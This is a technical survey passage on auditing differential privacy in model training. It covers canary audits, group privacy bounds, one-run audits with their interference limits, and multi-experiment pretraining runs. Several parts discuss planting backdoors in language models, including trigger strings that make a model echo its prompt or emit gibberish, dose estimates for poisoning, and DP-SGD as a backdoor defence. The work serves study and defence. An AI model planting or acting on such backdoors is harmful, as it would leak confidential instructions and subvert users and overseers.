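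A disposition may also show up as a pattern across many answers. Lu and colleagues showed how to audit with a whole list of numbers that describes a model. They trained a classifier to tell whether a list came from a model trained on the original data or the altered data, then used its output as the yes-or-no test. They applied this to simple models such as logistic regression and random forests, but the mathematics would be the same for a list of a language model's scores on hundreds of prompts.

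The value of ε is only loosely related to any one behaviour, because it describes the most revealing test anyone could devise. A proved ε of 0.1 limits one record's effect on every behaviour, including flattery. But if the proved value is 8, the effect on flattery could still be zero, and a flattery test that finds no effect is compatible with any ε.

### What dividing by k costs

Jagielski and colleagues planted at most eight copies of a record. Teaching a language model a trait usually takes many more documents, and dividing by k then reduces the bound to almost zero. The table shows the highest bound an auditor can get from 500 models of each kind, and how many models the auditor would need to prove that ε is at least 1. Both columns assume perfect detection, 99% confidence and a δ of 0. The last row uses 250 records, about as many documents as researchers have used to plant a backdoor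 in a large language model.

| Planted records (k) | Highest possible bound on ε | Models of each kind needed to prove ε ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.54 | 17 |
| 8 | 0.57 | About 15,800 |
| 250 | 0.018 | About 2 × 10^109 |

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that training more models barely helps, because the ceiling grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

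Although the bound for a single document is nearly uninformative, the evidence about the behaviour can still be strong. If 500 out of 500 models show a trait after training on 250 documents, and none of 500 shows it without them, the documents clearly caused the trait and together multiplied its probability by at least 94. An experimenter who cares about the trait can report this effect for the whole group. Modi and colleagues do this for 500 mislabelled images that they planted together in the training data of a model with a proved ε of 10. They report a value of 3.54 for the group and warn that there is no formal way to convert it into a value for one record.

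One obstacle to such a conversion is δ. When δ is above 0, the full rule of group privacy has an extra term:

p₀ ≤ e^(kε) · p₁ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

This changes little for an audit with a few planted records. With eight records and a δ of one in 100,000, the extra term at the ceiling is about a tenth of a percentage point. But the term grows quickly with the number of records when ε is large. At VaultGemma's ε of 2 and δ of about one in ten billion, it is above 1 by 13 sequences of text, so the guarantee doesn't limit how much a trait that runs through 13 sequences can change the model's behaviour.

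Dividing by k can also hide how a trait develops. The calculation only shows that at least one of the k swaps changed the probability by the stated factor. If the first 100 documents do nothing and the next 50 produce the whole effect, a few documents matter far more than 0.018 suggests. An auditor could look for such a jump by putting 120 of the documents in both datasets and varying only the 121st. This test is valid, with k equal to 1, because the guarantee covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record. But the auditor would have to guess where the jump is and need many models to detect the effect of one document.

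The same weakness appears when private training serves as a defence. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for studying how defences affect different risks, tests DP-SGD against backdoors of several sizes. With six planted records, the backdoor worked only 17.4% of the time even in an unprotected model. With 3,367 records, so many gradients point the same way that limiting each one does not stop the backdoor. A developer who tested only one of these sizes would misjudge the defence.

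A developer could protect against the whole group by treating it as a single record and clipping its combined gradient. This might work for documents from one website or user, but it would not work for a theme that many unconnected people write about, because the developer would have to know in advance which documents belong together.

### How close audits come to the proved value

For a single record, auditors have closed much of the gap that Jagielski and colleagues left. Nasr and colleagues gave the auditor far more access, letting it see every update during training and insert a gradient directly instead of planting a record. At each step, the auditor measures how far the noisy sum of gradients points in the direction of the inserted gradient. One training run yields thousands of these observations, and two runs are enough for an audit. For an image classifier with a proved ε of 8, the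 lower bound was 7.09, and for a proved ε of 1 it was 0.95.

Such audits can find mistakes in software. In one test, Nasr and colleagues clipped the gradients after averaging them instead of before, a programming error that breaks the privacy guarantee. The program reported an ε of 1.27, but the audit showed that the true value was above 35.

The gap was much wider when only the finished model was visible, as is usually the case for someone who studies behaviour. Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with a blank or mislabelled image and 1,000 without it. At a proved ε of 8, the best bound was about 1.6, and they found no meaningful bound for a model trained on random pixels and labels. Much of this protection came from the noise. When they clipped the gradients but added no noise, the bounds ranged from 23.4 to 41.0, close to the maximum of 44.0 for that number of models.

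These figures are far above the limit of about 5.6 that Clopper-Pearson intervals alone would set for 1,000 models of each kind at 95% confidence. Nasr and colleagues exceeded that limit by assuming that the test's two error rates follow the pattern produced by bell-curve noise. An auditor who knows this pattern can estimate the rate of very rare errors from the rate of common ones. The assumption suits DP-SGD because it adds bell-curve noise, but it is not exactly true when training uses random batches or hides the intermediate updates.

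By August 2026, according to Modi and colleagues, researchers had reported bounds within about 30% of the proved ε in a broad range of settings, including some where the auditor sees only the final model. But Modi and colleagues show that these results depend on two shortcuts, the assumption about the curve and choosing the threshold on the same models that provide the bound. Nasr and colleagues had themselves called the second shortcut technically invalid but common. When Modi and colleagues set models aside for choosing the threshold, as Jagielski and colleagues had done, the bounds were often three to ten times lower.

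Their own audit of a model that reads handwritten digits shows the difference. They trained 200 models with a blank image in the data and 200 without it, using a method with a proved ε of 10. The audit gave a lower bound of 3.71 with both shortcuts, but at most 0.67 with Clopper-Pearson intervals and separate models for choosing the threshold. The claim that audits nearly match the proved ε is probably right when the auditor sees every update, but the strictly valid bounds for finished models are still far below the proved value.

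Modi and colleagues also found a way to make the audits fail. During training they repeatedly dropped the records with the largest gradients in each class, up to a tenth of the data in total. The proved ε stayed at 10. Without this filter, ClipBKD gave bounds of 3.46 for the handwritten digits and 2.93 for a set of photographs, and with it both fell to zero. Either the filtered training is much more private than its proof shows, or the filter removes the kind of odd record that auditors plant. When Modi and colleagues inserted gradients designed to exploit the filter, the value for the group rose from 4.43 to 27.26, so the second explanation is at least partly right. Companies that filter unusual documents out of their training data could have the same problem, because the filter may remove an auditor's canary but keep ordinary-looking documents that teach the same behaviour.

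### Removing a record or replacing it

An auditor can compare a dataset with a copy that lacks one record, or with a copy that has a different record in its place. Differential privacy has a version for each comparison, and the same training method has a different ε under each. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so by group privacy the ε for replacement is at most twice the ε for removal. Pradhan, Jälkö and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Membership* that most software for private training reports the ε for removal, which is the smaller of the two.

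They showed that the difference between removing and replacing a record matters in practice by planting pairs of gradients that pull the model in opposite directions, each with the maximum length C that clipping allows. Removing one of these gradients changes the total by C, while replacing it with its opposite changes the total by 2C. They then fine-tuned the last layer of an image model and tried to tell which gradient of the pair it had trained on. The resulting lower bound on ε was higher than the value proved for removal but consistent with the value proved for replacement. The software's guarantee was still correct, because it covered whether a record was present, while the audit tested what the record contained.

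The privacy loss measured with ordinary planted images also exceeded the guarantee for removal in some of the fine-tuned models, mainly when each training step used a large share of the data. In models that Pradhan and colleagues trained from scratch on shopping histories, only the loss measured with planted gradients exceeded it.

Jagielski and colleagues replaced records, so their lower bound of 0.46 applies to replacing a record. If the proved value of 4 is for adding or removing a record, the comparable lower bound is half as large, 0.23.

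The choice also changes what an experiment on behaviour measures. Suppose a researcher trains some models on documents that praise flattery and others on documents that criticise it. The difference between the two groups may be up to twice as large, in terms of ε, as the effect of either set of documents alone. To tell whether the praise made the first group flatter more or the criticism made the second group flatter less, the researcher also needs a third group trained on neither set.

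## Auditing with many canaries in one training run

Jagielski and colleagues trained 2,000 tiny models to get a single lower bound on ε, which would take too much compute with a large language model. Steinke and colleagues got a bound from one model by creating many canaries and deciding separately for each one whether to include it in the training data. This one-run audit takes little more compute than the training itself, but it can miss leaks that an audit with many runs would find. One reason is that canaries can mask one another's effects, which is also a risk when planting several behaviours in the same model.

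### The procedure

1. The auditor prepares a set of canaries and flips a fair coin for each. Heads puts the canary in the training data, and tails leaves it out. All the ordinary data stay in.
2. The developer trains one model on the resulting dataset.
3. The auditor gives every canary a score, whether it went in or not. With a finished model, the usual score is the loss on the canary, and a lower loss counts as a higher score.
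4. The auditor guesses "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and abstains on the rest.
5. The auditor compares the guesses with the coins and counts the correct ones.

The canaries left out of training serve the same purpose as the models trained without the canary in a many-run audit. The auditor can use any score computed from the model, so a canary could also be a backdoor. An auditor might prepare 100 triggers, each with its own response, and score each trigger by how often it produces that response.

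Abstaining helps because many canaries have only a faint effect on the model. Suppose an auditor guesses about all of 1,000 canaries and gets 600 right, including 90 of the 100 most confident guesses. From all 1,000 guesses, the auditor can show only that ε is at least about 0.3, at 95% confidence. From the 100 most confident, the auditor can show that it is at least about 1.6. The auditor must pick those 100 by their scores, before looking at the coin flips.

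### The limit on correct guesses

The limit that differential privacy puts on membership inference applies to each coin: when δ is 0, a guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Steinke and colleagues proved that a whole set of guesses can do no better than if each one were right independently with this probability:

P[ W ≥ v ] ≤ P[ Binomial(r, e^ε/(e^ε + 1)) ≥ v ]

Here W is the number of correct guesses out of r, and v is any number. Binomial(r, p) is the number of heads in r independent flips of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

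When δ is 0, the limit cannot be tightened, because one algorithm reaches it. This algorithm would report each canary's coin the way respondents answer in the survey technique from 1965, giving the true answer 75% of the time, which makes ε equal to ln 3. The auditor could then guess each coin correctly 75% of the time, the highest success rate that this ε allows.

### Why independent coins avoid the division by k

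Steinke and colleagues consider the canaries one at a time in their proof, so the auditor does not have to rely on group privacy. Group privacy would require dividing the bound by hundreds, because two random selections from 1,000 canaries differ in about 500 of them.

Before training, the first canary has a 50% chance of being in. Whatever the other coins were, including or excluding this canary changes one record, so the model that came out was at most e^ε times as likely with it as without it. Bayes' rule then gives

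P(in | model) = 1 / (1 + P(model | out)/P(model | in)) ≤ e^ε/(e^ε + 1)

and the same limit holds for "out". Now suppose the auditor learns the first coin and moves on to the second canary. The coins are independent, so the second canary still had a 50% chance of being in, and again only one record is at stake. The same limit applies, and the argument continues in this way to the last canary. Each guess has at most this chance of being right, whatever the earlier coins were, so the total cannot beat the binomial.

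The guesses don't have to be independent, and they usually aren't, because they all come from one model. Earlier auditors also made many guesses per run, but they treated them as independent samples without proving that this was valid.

The coin flips that decide whether each canary is included have to be independent. If a single flip decided for all 1,000 canaries, the auditor would get every guess right or every guess wrong, which is no more evidence than one guess. The two possible datasets would also differ in 1,000 records.

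Group privacy still applies to the copies or documents that make up a single canary, so the auditor would have to divide by 250 for a backdoor that takes 250 documents to plant.

When δ is above 0, the chance of reaching a given number of correct guesses can exceed the binomial probability by at most 2mδ, where m is the number of canaries, and the excess is usually much smaller. With 1,000 canaries and VaultGemma's δ, it is at most about two in ten million, so δ matters far less here than under group privacy.

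### From correct guesses to a bound on ε

Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. If 90% were the true success rate, e^ε would be 90/10 = 9, so the point estimate of ε is ln 9, or about 2.2. But the auditor may have been lucky. A guesser with a true success rate of 83.6% gets 90 or more right in 5% of audits, so 83.6% is the lowest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. The lower bound on ε is therefore ln(83.6/16.4), or about 1.6. At this confidence level, at most one audit in 20 gives a bound above the true ε.

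The table shows the same calculation for other results, with δ equal to 0.

| Correct guesses | Point estimate of ε | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 59 of 100 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 90 of 100 | 2.20 | 1.63 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 2.20 | 2.02 |
| 100 of 100 | Infinite | 3.49 |
| 5,000 of 5,000 | Infinite | 7.42 |

Large values of ε are hard to prove even when every guess is correct. At ε = 8, the best possible guesser makes about one mistake in 3,000 guesses, so an auditor needs thousands of guesses to show that mistakes are that rare.

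### Results on an image classifier

Steinke and colleagues audited a classifier privately trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. Their 5,000 canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76% at a proved ε of 8. In the strongest version of the audit, they could see every training step and insert gradients instead of images. Each inserted gradient was zero for every parameter except one, and no two canaries shared a parameter. Each canary's score measured how far training had moved the model in that canary's direction.

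The resulting bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for proved values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Nasr and colleagues had come much closer to the proved values with the same access, but they used two runs and assumed that the errors follow a bell curve. Steinke and colleagues didn't need that assumption. They tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which makes the true confidence somewhat lower than 95%, but they give an extended theorem that corrects for this.

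The bounds are much weaker when the auditor can plant only images and see only the final model. When the auditor could see every training step, planting more canaries always helped, though with diminishing benefit, and adding ordinary training images made no difference. When the auditor could see only the final model, adding ordinary images weakened the audit considerably, and planting more canaries sometimes made it worse. With only a few canaries, the auditor makes too few guesses for a confident bound, but a model may not have the capacity to memorise thousands of them.

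In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) audited a similar CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,000 canaries. They tried ordinary photographs, mislabelled photographs and two kinds of specially optimised images as canaries. The table compares the average bounds from their 15 audits with those that Steinke and colleagues got with access to every training step.

| Proved ε | Every step visible | Final model only, ordinary photographs | Final model only, best of four kinds of canary |
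|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 3.5 | – | – |
| 10 | – | 0.21 | 0.98 |

The final-model bounds also vary widely from audit to audit. At a proved ε of 4, the best average bound was 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.32, so a single audit could easily give a bound near zero. As with many-run audits, it is unclear how much of the gap between the proved ε and the audited bound comes from weak canaries and how much from real privacy in the finished model.

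### Leaks that one run can miss

Even the best possible canaries and guesses would not close the gap completely. In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) prove that a one-run audit can miss three kinds of leak. They illustrate each with a toy algorithm whose ε is infinite, even though an auditor can do little or no better than random guessing. In their version of the audit, the coin flip determines which of two possible values each record takes.

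The first algorithm, Name and Shame, is a variant of the one that Aerni and colleagues imagined. It picks one record at random and publishes it. The auditor can be certain about that record but learns nothing about the others. A blind guess is right half the time, so it takes at least five correct guesses to prove any ε above 0 at 95% confidence, and the published record provides only one. As the auditor makes more guesses about the other records, the success rate falls towards 50%.

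The All or Nothing algorithm publishes the whole dataset with some small probability and otherwise outputs nothing. If that probability is 1%, an auditor guessing whether each canary was included can be right at most 50.5% of the time on average. In 99 audits out of 100 the algorithm outputs nothing, however many canaries the auditor plants, so only more runs can help. Similarly, if a training method gave one model in a hundred a harmful disposition, a test of a single model would nearly always miss it.

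### XOR and joint effects

Keinan and colleagues' third algorithm, XOR, outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The table shows every case for two canaries, A and B, where an included canary counts as 1.

| Canary A | Canary B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Out | Out | 0 |
| In | Out | 1 |
| Out | In | 1 |
| In | In | 0 |

If the output is 1, exactly one canary was included, and it is equally likely to have been A or B. If the output is 0, it is equally likely that both were included or that neither was. Any guess about either canary therefore has a 50% chance of being right. Yet adding or removing either one always changes the output. Keinan and colleagues prove that the success rate is exactly 50% for two or more inputs, whatever the guessing strategy. Abstaining doesn't help, because no guess is better than any other.

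Repeating the audit with new coin flips doesn't help either. The output is 1 half the time whether or not A is included, so comparing averages shows no effect from A. But an auditor who knows whether B was included can work out from the output whether A was. Differential privacy protects each record even from someone who knows all the others, while the auditor in a one-run audit knows only that a coin flip decided whether each record was included. A many-run audit avoids the problem by holding B fixed, so runs with A always give a different output from runs without it.

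The auditor could also guess whether A's and B's coins landed the same way, and would be right every time. But this works only if the auditor already suspects that these two canaries act together. With 1,000 canaries there are almost 500,000 pairs, and if the output is the XOR of all 1,000 coins, the auditor can learn nothing from it about any group of 999.

Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, explain this problem more generally. They treat each coin as a bit that the auditor sends through a noisy channel, where training is the noise and the bits can interfere with one another. If the auditor knew which of the other canaries were in, they might be able to tell from the model whether A was in. But the auditor doesn't know this and has to average over all the possibilities, which Xiang and colleagues prove can only make "in" and "out" harder to tell apart.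 With XOR the cases cancel exactly, because an output of 1 means that A was in if B was out, and that A was out if B was in.

A language model is unlikely to compute an XOR of its training documents, but simpler joint effects could hide a behaviour just as well. Suppose a trait appears only once a model has trained on at least 100 of 250 planted documents. If each document is included on a fair coin flip, the model trains on about 125 of them, and on at least 100 in more than 99.9% of cases, so the trait would nearly always appear. If the trait needed 150 documents, it would almost never appear. In both cases, no single document would seem to matter. A researcher could detect either effect by varying the share of documents included instead of always including about half.

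### How much interference an auditor can accept

Private training adds up the gradients of many records, which is more like counting than like XOR. An algorithm that outputs the exact number of included canaries also has an infinite ε, because anyone who knew all the other coin flips could subtract them from the count and find the last one. An auditor who doesn't know the other flips learns very little from the count. With 1,000 canaries, the best strategy is to guess "in" for all of them if the count is above 500 and "out" if it is below, and this is right about 51% of the time on average.

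Steinke and colleagues avoided interference between canaries by giving each inserted gradient its own parameter. Xiang and colleagues argue that auditors should always avoid interference. That makes sense when the number of canaries is fixed, but avoiding interference can limit how many the auditor can plant. Keinan and colleagues simulated private training with 1,000 parameters and a proved ε of 2, and let the auditor make 100 guesses. The average lower bound on ε was 0.49 with one canary per parameter and 0.62 with eight. The larger set contained more canaries that the auditor could guess with confidence, and up to a point this outweighed the interference.

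They also propose an adaptive audit, in which the auditor learns each canary's coin before moving on to the next. The guarantee still holds, because the limit on each guess applies whatever the earlier coins were. Suppose an algorithm takes many pairs of canaries and outputs the XOR of the two coins in each pair. An adaptive auditor can abstain on the first canary in each pair, learn its coin, and then guess the second correctly every time.

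In a simulation of one step of private training, the ordinary bounds began to fall when more than five canaries shared a parameter, while the adaptive bounds kept rising. Keinan and colleagues leave a full test on private training for future work.

### Canaries that interfere less

Auditors who can plant only images cannot give each canary its own parameter. Dagréou and colleagues tried to separate canaries in a similar way by choosing and altering the images. Their method, IBIS, first estimates how much each training image affects the model's loss on that image and on others. It then picks 1,000 canaries one by one, favouring images whose effect on their own loss is large compared with the largest effect that any already chosen canary has on that loss.

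IBIS then adjusts the pixels to make the canaries easier to detect, with a penalty for any two canaries that the model represents in similar ways. The penalty comes from a result about linear regression, where adding canary 1 to the training data changes the loss on canary 2 by

γ · x₁ᵀ K⁻¹ x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the canaries' input features, K is a matrix computed from the rest of the training inputs, and γ is a number that depends on both canaries and the model. If x₁ᵀ K⁻¹ x₂ is 0, the first canary has no effect on the loss for the second. Dagréou and colleagues apply this to neural networks by treating the last layer as a linear model that takes the earlier layers' features as input. The result is exact for regression but only a guide for a deep network.

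They also measured interference directly. For a sample of canaries, they compared each canary's score with and without it in the training data, and repeated this for ten random selections of the other canaries. Without interference, the difference would be the same each time. The penalty reduced the variation in this difference, relative to its average size, by about a factor of ten. At a false positive rate of 5%, the true positive rate rose from 11% to 31%. Researchers who plant several behaviours in one model could test for interference in the same way, but they would need many training runs.

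On CIFAR-10 models trained without privacy protection, IBIS canaries scored 31%, compared with 22% for mislabelled photographs and 15% for canaries from an earlier optimisation method by Boglioni and colleagues. Ordinary photographs scored 5%, the same as chance. IBIS took 1.2 hours to make its canaries, compared with a reported 96 to 120 hours for the earlier method. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, IBIS had a smaller lead over mislabelled photographs, scoring 35% to their 33%.

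Private training removes most of these gains. At a proved ε of 10, the average bound was 0.98 for IBIS and 0.86 for the earlier method, a difference well within the variation between audits. At a proved ε of 4, IBIS averaged 0.21, slightly less than ordinary photographs did. The canaries must also suit the training method. When training randomly cropped and flipped the images, canaries made with these changes had a true positive rate of 31%, compared with 21% for canaries made without them.

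Audits that train many models still detect canaries at a higher rate than one-run audits. Dagréou and colleagues optimised a single canary, trained 1,288 models with or without it, and detected it with a true positive rate of 72%. Training those models took 167.5 hours on one graphics processor, while making the IBIS canaries and running the one-run audit took about 1.3 hours. The 72% rate is not strictly comparable with the one-run rate, because it is measured across models and the one-run rate is measured across canaries in a single model.

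### Using the whole score

A one-run audit normally turns each score into a guess of "in" or "out", which discards information about how high or low the score was. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, keep the scores themselves. Like Nasr and colleagues, they measure at each training step how far the noisy sum of gradients points in the canary's direction. They add up these measurements over T steps and divide by √T. If the canary was out, the result contains only noise. If it was in, each step also had a probability q of including its gradient, which has length C. With σ as the standard deviation of the noise, the scores follow these two bell curves, the second one approximately:

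out: mean 0, variance σ²
in: mean √T · q · C, variance σ² + q(1 − q)C²

The auditor estimates both curves from the scores, considers every pair of curves compatible with the scores at 95% confidence, and reports the smallest ε that any of those pairs implies.

With the training settings that Agrawal and colleagues report (2,500 steps, q = 0.0819, C = 1 and σ = 2.62), the curves are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. A cut-off halfway between them classifies only about 78% of canaries correctly, which would suggest an ε of about 1.3. Evidence of a much larger ε appears only in extreme scores, which are rare even among thousands of canaries. As in the audits by Nasr and colleagues, knowing the shape of the curves makes up for this shortage.

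For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5,000 canaries and a proved ε of 8, the Gaussian method gave a lower bound of 6.65. Counting correct guesses gave 3.33, and a 2025 method by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri gave 4.70. With 100 canaries, the Gaussian method gave a higher bound than either of the others did with nearly 2,500.

Agrawal and colleagues also planted three errors in the training code, each of which made the true ε larger than the claimed value of 8. An audit detects an error if its lower bound on ε is above 8.

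| Error in the training code | True ε | Counting correct guesses | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Gaussian method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise set for half the actual clipping length | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps, with no extra noise | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Records sampled at twice the stated rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

The Gaussian method detected all three errors, while counting correct guesses detected none. But its bounds are valid only if the scores follow bell curves, an assumption similar to one Modi and colleagues criticised in many-run audits. The auditor must also see every training step, each canary's gradient must always have the full clipped length, and the ordinary records must not push the model in the canary's direction. Inserted gradients meet the length condition by design, and the ordinary records had no detectable effect on the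 scores in Agrawal and colleagues' tests.

These conditions are much harder to justify for a behaviour measured in a finished model. Nautiyal's three identical runs produced the secret word at very different rates, and three results are far too few to show how such scores are distributed.

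## Ten experiments planted in one pretraining run

The canaries in a one-run audit are usually all of one kind, and the auditor gives each the same test. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Sebastian Bordt and Martin Pawelczyk (2026) instead planted invented facts, maths problems, exam answers, canaries and backdoors in a single pretraining run, and measured a different outcome for each. Training a language model from scratch costs too much for most individual questions about training data, so they split the cost across ten experiments. The results are valid only if the experiments don't change one another's outcomes, so they also devised a way to check for such interference before training starts.

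### The design

OLMo 2 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data, its order and copies of the models saved during training. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained the version with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, replacing 1.8% of them with material for their experiments. This took 15 days on eight graphics processors. They also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

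The comparison model started from the same random parameters as the model with the planted data and was trained on the same text in the same order, except for the replaced 1.8%. Bordt and Pawelczyk took AI2's checkpoint from step 90,000 and trained it for the last 10,000 steps in the same way as their own model, but without the planted data. The starting parameters and the order of the data therefore can't explain a difference between the two models. Random variation between runs still could, because there is only one model of each kind.

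Of the 3.7 billion replacement tokens, 2.6 billion were ordinary text from the same sources as the rest of the data, and only about 250 million were as strange as canaries or triggers. Bordt and Pawelczyk included two of the ten experiments for other researchers to use and report no results for them.

### What the model learned

One experiment added 500,000 artificial school maths problems, which made up 0.09% of the data. Each took at most ten steps to solve. The table shows how often the two models solved new problems of the same type.

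| Steps needed | Trained with the problems | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 39.2% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 51.5% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 12 | 6.4% | 2.6% |

The effect on short problems is far too large to be random variation between runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk also cite the gain on problems longer than any in the training data, but 6.4% is only slightly above the 4.3% expected from guessing. The smallest model, with 179 million parameters, did poorly even on one-step problems, so an experimenter who tested only a small model could wrongly conclude that the data had no effect.

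Another experiment planted two backdoors. When a prompt ended with a rare punctuation mark repeated ten times, the model repeated the prompt back, which could expose confidential instructions. Ten ballot-box symbols made it write gibberish. The first backdoor used 0.1% of the data and the second 0.01%. Without the triggers, the model behaved much like the comparison model. In the original experiment, other researchers trained a separate model for each backdoor.

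The canary experiment repeated Panda and colleagues' comparison in pretraining instead of fine-tuning. Rare tokens were again the easiest to detect, followed by tokens to which the model assigned low probability, and then random tokens. Including a rare-token canary 16 times instead of once doubled the measured leakage. For canaries that appeared only once, Bordt and Pawelczyk got a stronger signal by adding random noise to a passage's token embeddings and later checking whether the model's gradient on that passage pointed in the direction of the noise. Ordinary conversations that appeared once left no detectable trace.

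The dose in these experiments was fixed in advance, but for the invented facts Bordt and Pawelczyk adjusted it during training. They started with four fictional texts, one of them about a government on Mars, and had another language model paraphrase each text 10,000 times. Every 1,000 steps they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answers to questions about the texts, and adjusted the number of paraphrases to keep this probability near a rising target. By the end they had used 26 million tokens, or 0.012% of the data, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. The same method could be used to estimate how much data it takes to produce a behaviour, although a result from four texts is only a rough guide.

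In one experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk removed text instead of adding it. They found 1,000 passages that the comparison model could complete word for word, and took every exact copy out of the new model's training data. The new model still completed 74.4% of the passages. Many of the passages the comparison model had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate, which appear on the web in many slightly different versions.

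### When experiments are independent

The planted data barely affected the model's general ability. On 10,000 benchmark questions that neither model had trained on, the comparison model scored 55.51% and the model with the experiments scored 55.15%, a difference of 36 questions. Their losses on new text were 2.6088 and 2.6100. But these averages could have stayed the same even if one experiment had greatly changed another's result.

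The five experiments that repeated earlier work are better evidence about interference, because other researchers had already obtained the findings in separate runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk reproduced all five, but they looked for the same general pattern rather than the same numbers, so they would not have detected moderate interference.

They define independence as follows. Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i in a model trained with the set S of experiments. The experiments are independent if

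Yᵢ({i}) and Yᵢ({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution

for every experiment i and every set T of the others. In other words, the outcome of an experiment must not depend on which other experiments share its run. A researcher can then estimate the effect of experiment i as Yᵢ(all ten) − Yᵢ(none), which takes two models however many experiments there are.

Statisticians who study cause and effect call a closely related condition "no interference": treating one unit must not change the outcome for another. A vaccine trial breaks this condition if vaccinated people protect their unvaccinated neighbours, because comparing the two groups then understates the vaccine's effect. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that the condition is hard to satisfy within one training run, because training on one planted item changes the parameters that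 the model uses to process the others. The paper, which Bordt co-wrote, adds that researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Interference can make an estimate of an effect's size wrong, whereas it only weakens a privacy auditor's bound on ε.

### Testing for dependence before training

Checking the definition directly would take a separate model for each of more than 1,000 combinations of experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk's cheaper test uses short stretches of extra training:

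1. Take a saved copy of the untouched model and train it for 100 more steps, replacing about 1% of the data with material from one experiment.
2. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, not just that one.
3. Repeat this for every other experiment, starting each time from the same saved copy, and then once with all the material together.

This gives a table with a row for each set of training data and a column for each outcome. The diagonal shows how much each experiment changed its own outcome. A large number anywhere else means that one experiment's data changed another's outcome.

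To decide how large a change had to be to count as real, they trained the untouched model for 2,000 steps with nothing planted and measured every outcome every 100 steps. A change had to be bigger than the gap between the highest and lowest scores in that stretch. The whole test takes about 3,000 training steps, compared with 100,000 for the main run.

For the planned experiments, no off-diagonal number exceeded this random variation. The result was the same for a copy saved much later in training and for OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In these larger models, the maths score varied by about a percentage point even with nothing planted, so the test would miss a dependence smaller than that.

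With standard benchmarks, by contrast, training on the answers to one could raise scores on another. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained on one benchmark at a time and measured the scores on ten. Training on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Training on all ten together raised scores more, on average, than training on each benchmark's answers alone. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the benchmarks contain similar questions. The result also shows that the test can detect a dependence when there is one.

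However, the test can miss interactions between experiments. Each off-diagonal number measures how one experiment's data alone changes another's outcome, not whether it changes the effect of the other's data. Suppose one dataset teaches a model to respond to a trigger, and a second teaches it to ignore strange symbols. The second dataset would not change the first experiment's outcome in a model that had never learned the trigger, so the two would look independent. Only the row with all the material together could reveal the interaction, and even there two opposite interactions could cancel out.

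It is also unclear how well 100 steps at a high dose predict what happens over a full run. Bordt and Pawelczyk couldn't use the test for the experiment that removed memorised passages, because leaving text out for 100 steps has no noticeable effect on a model that has already trained on it.

They recommend sharing a run only for experiments whose outcomes respond strongly to small changes in the data, and they warn that experiments that target similar behaviours may depend on each other. This warning probably applies to experiments on dispositions. Documents that encourage flattery and documents that encourage harmful advice could both affect how a model treats its users, much as the two science benchmarks draw on the same knowledge. An experimenter who planted both kinds in one run might be unable to tell which had caused a change.

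### Random doses in matched models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) also planted many kinds of text in one run, but assigned the number of copies of each item at random. They trained eight main models. Four were ordinary models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion tokens of training text. The other four had the same sizes and training text, plus planted biographies, chat logs, benchmark questions, and passages from books and Wikipedia.

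Each item appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and Wei and colleagues searched the rest of the data for copies that would have made these counts wrong. The planted text made up 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger one. Because the number of copies was random, items that appeared often were no simpler or more typical, on average, than items that appeared once. In ordinary web data, by contrast, a memorised sentence may have been easy to learn, frequently repeated, or both.

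The table shows how well a simple loss-based membership test separated planted items from items left out, in the models trained on 500 billion tokens. The numbers are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Copies | Book passages, 1 billion parameters | Book passages, 8 billion | Biographies, 1 billion | Biographies, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
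| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When Wei and colleagues ran the same test on the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, which had trained on none of these items, the scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.55. The scores for a single copy are therefore no better than chance. After training on 16 copies, the larger model had clearly memorised both kinds of text, while the smaller one had memorised the biographies much better than the passages.

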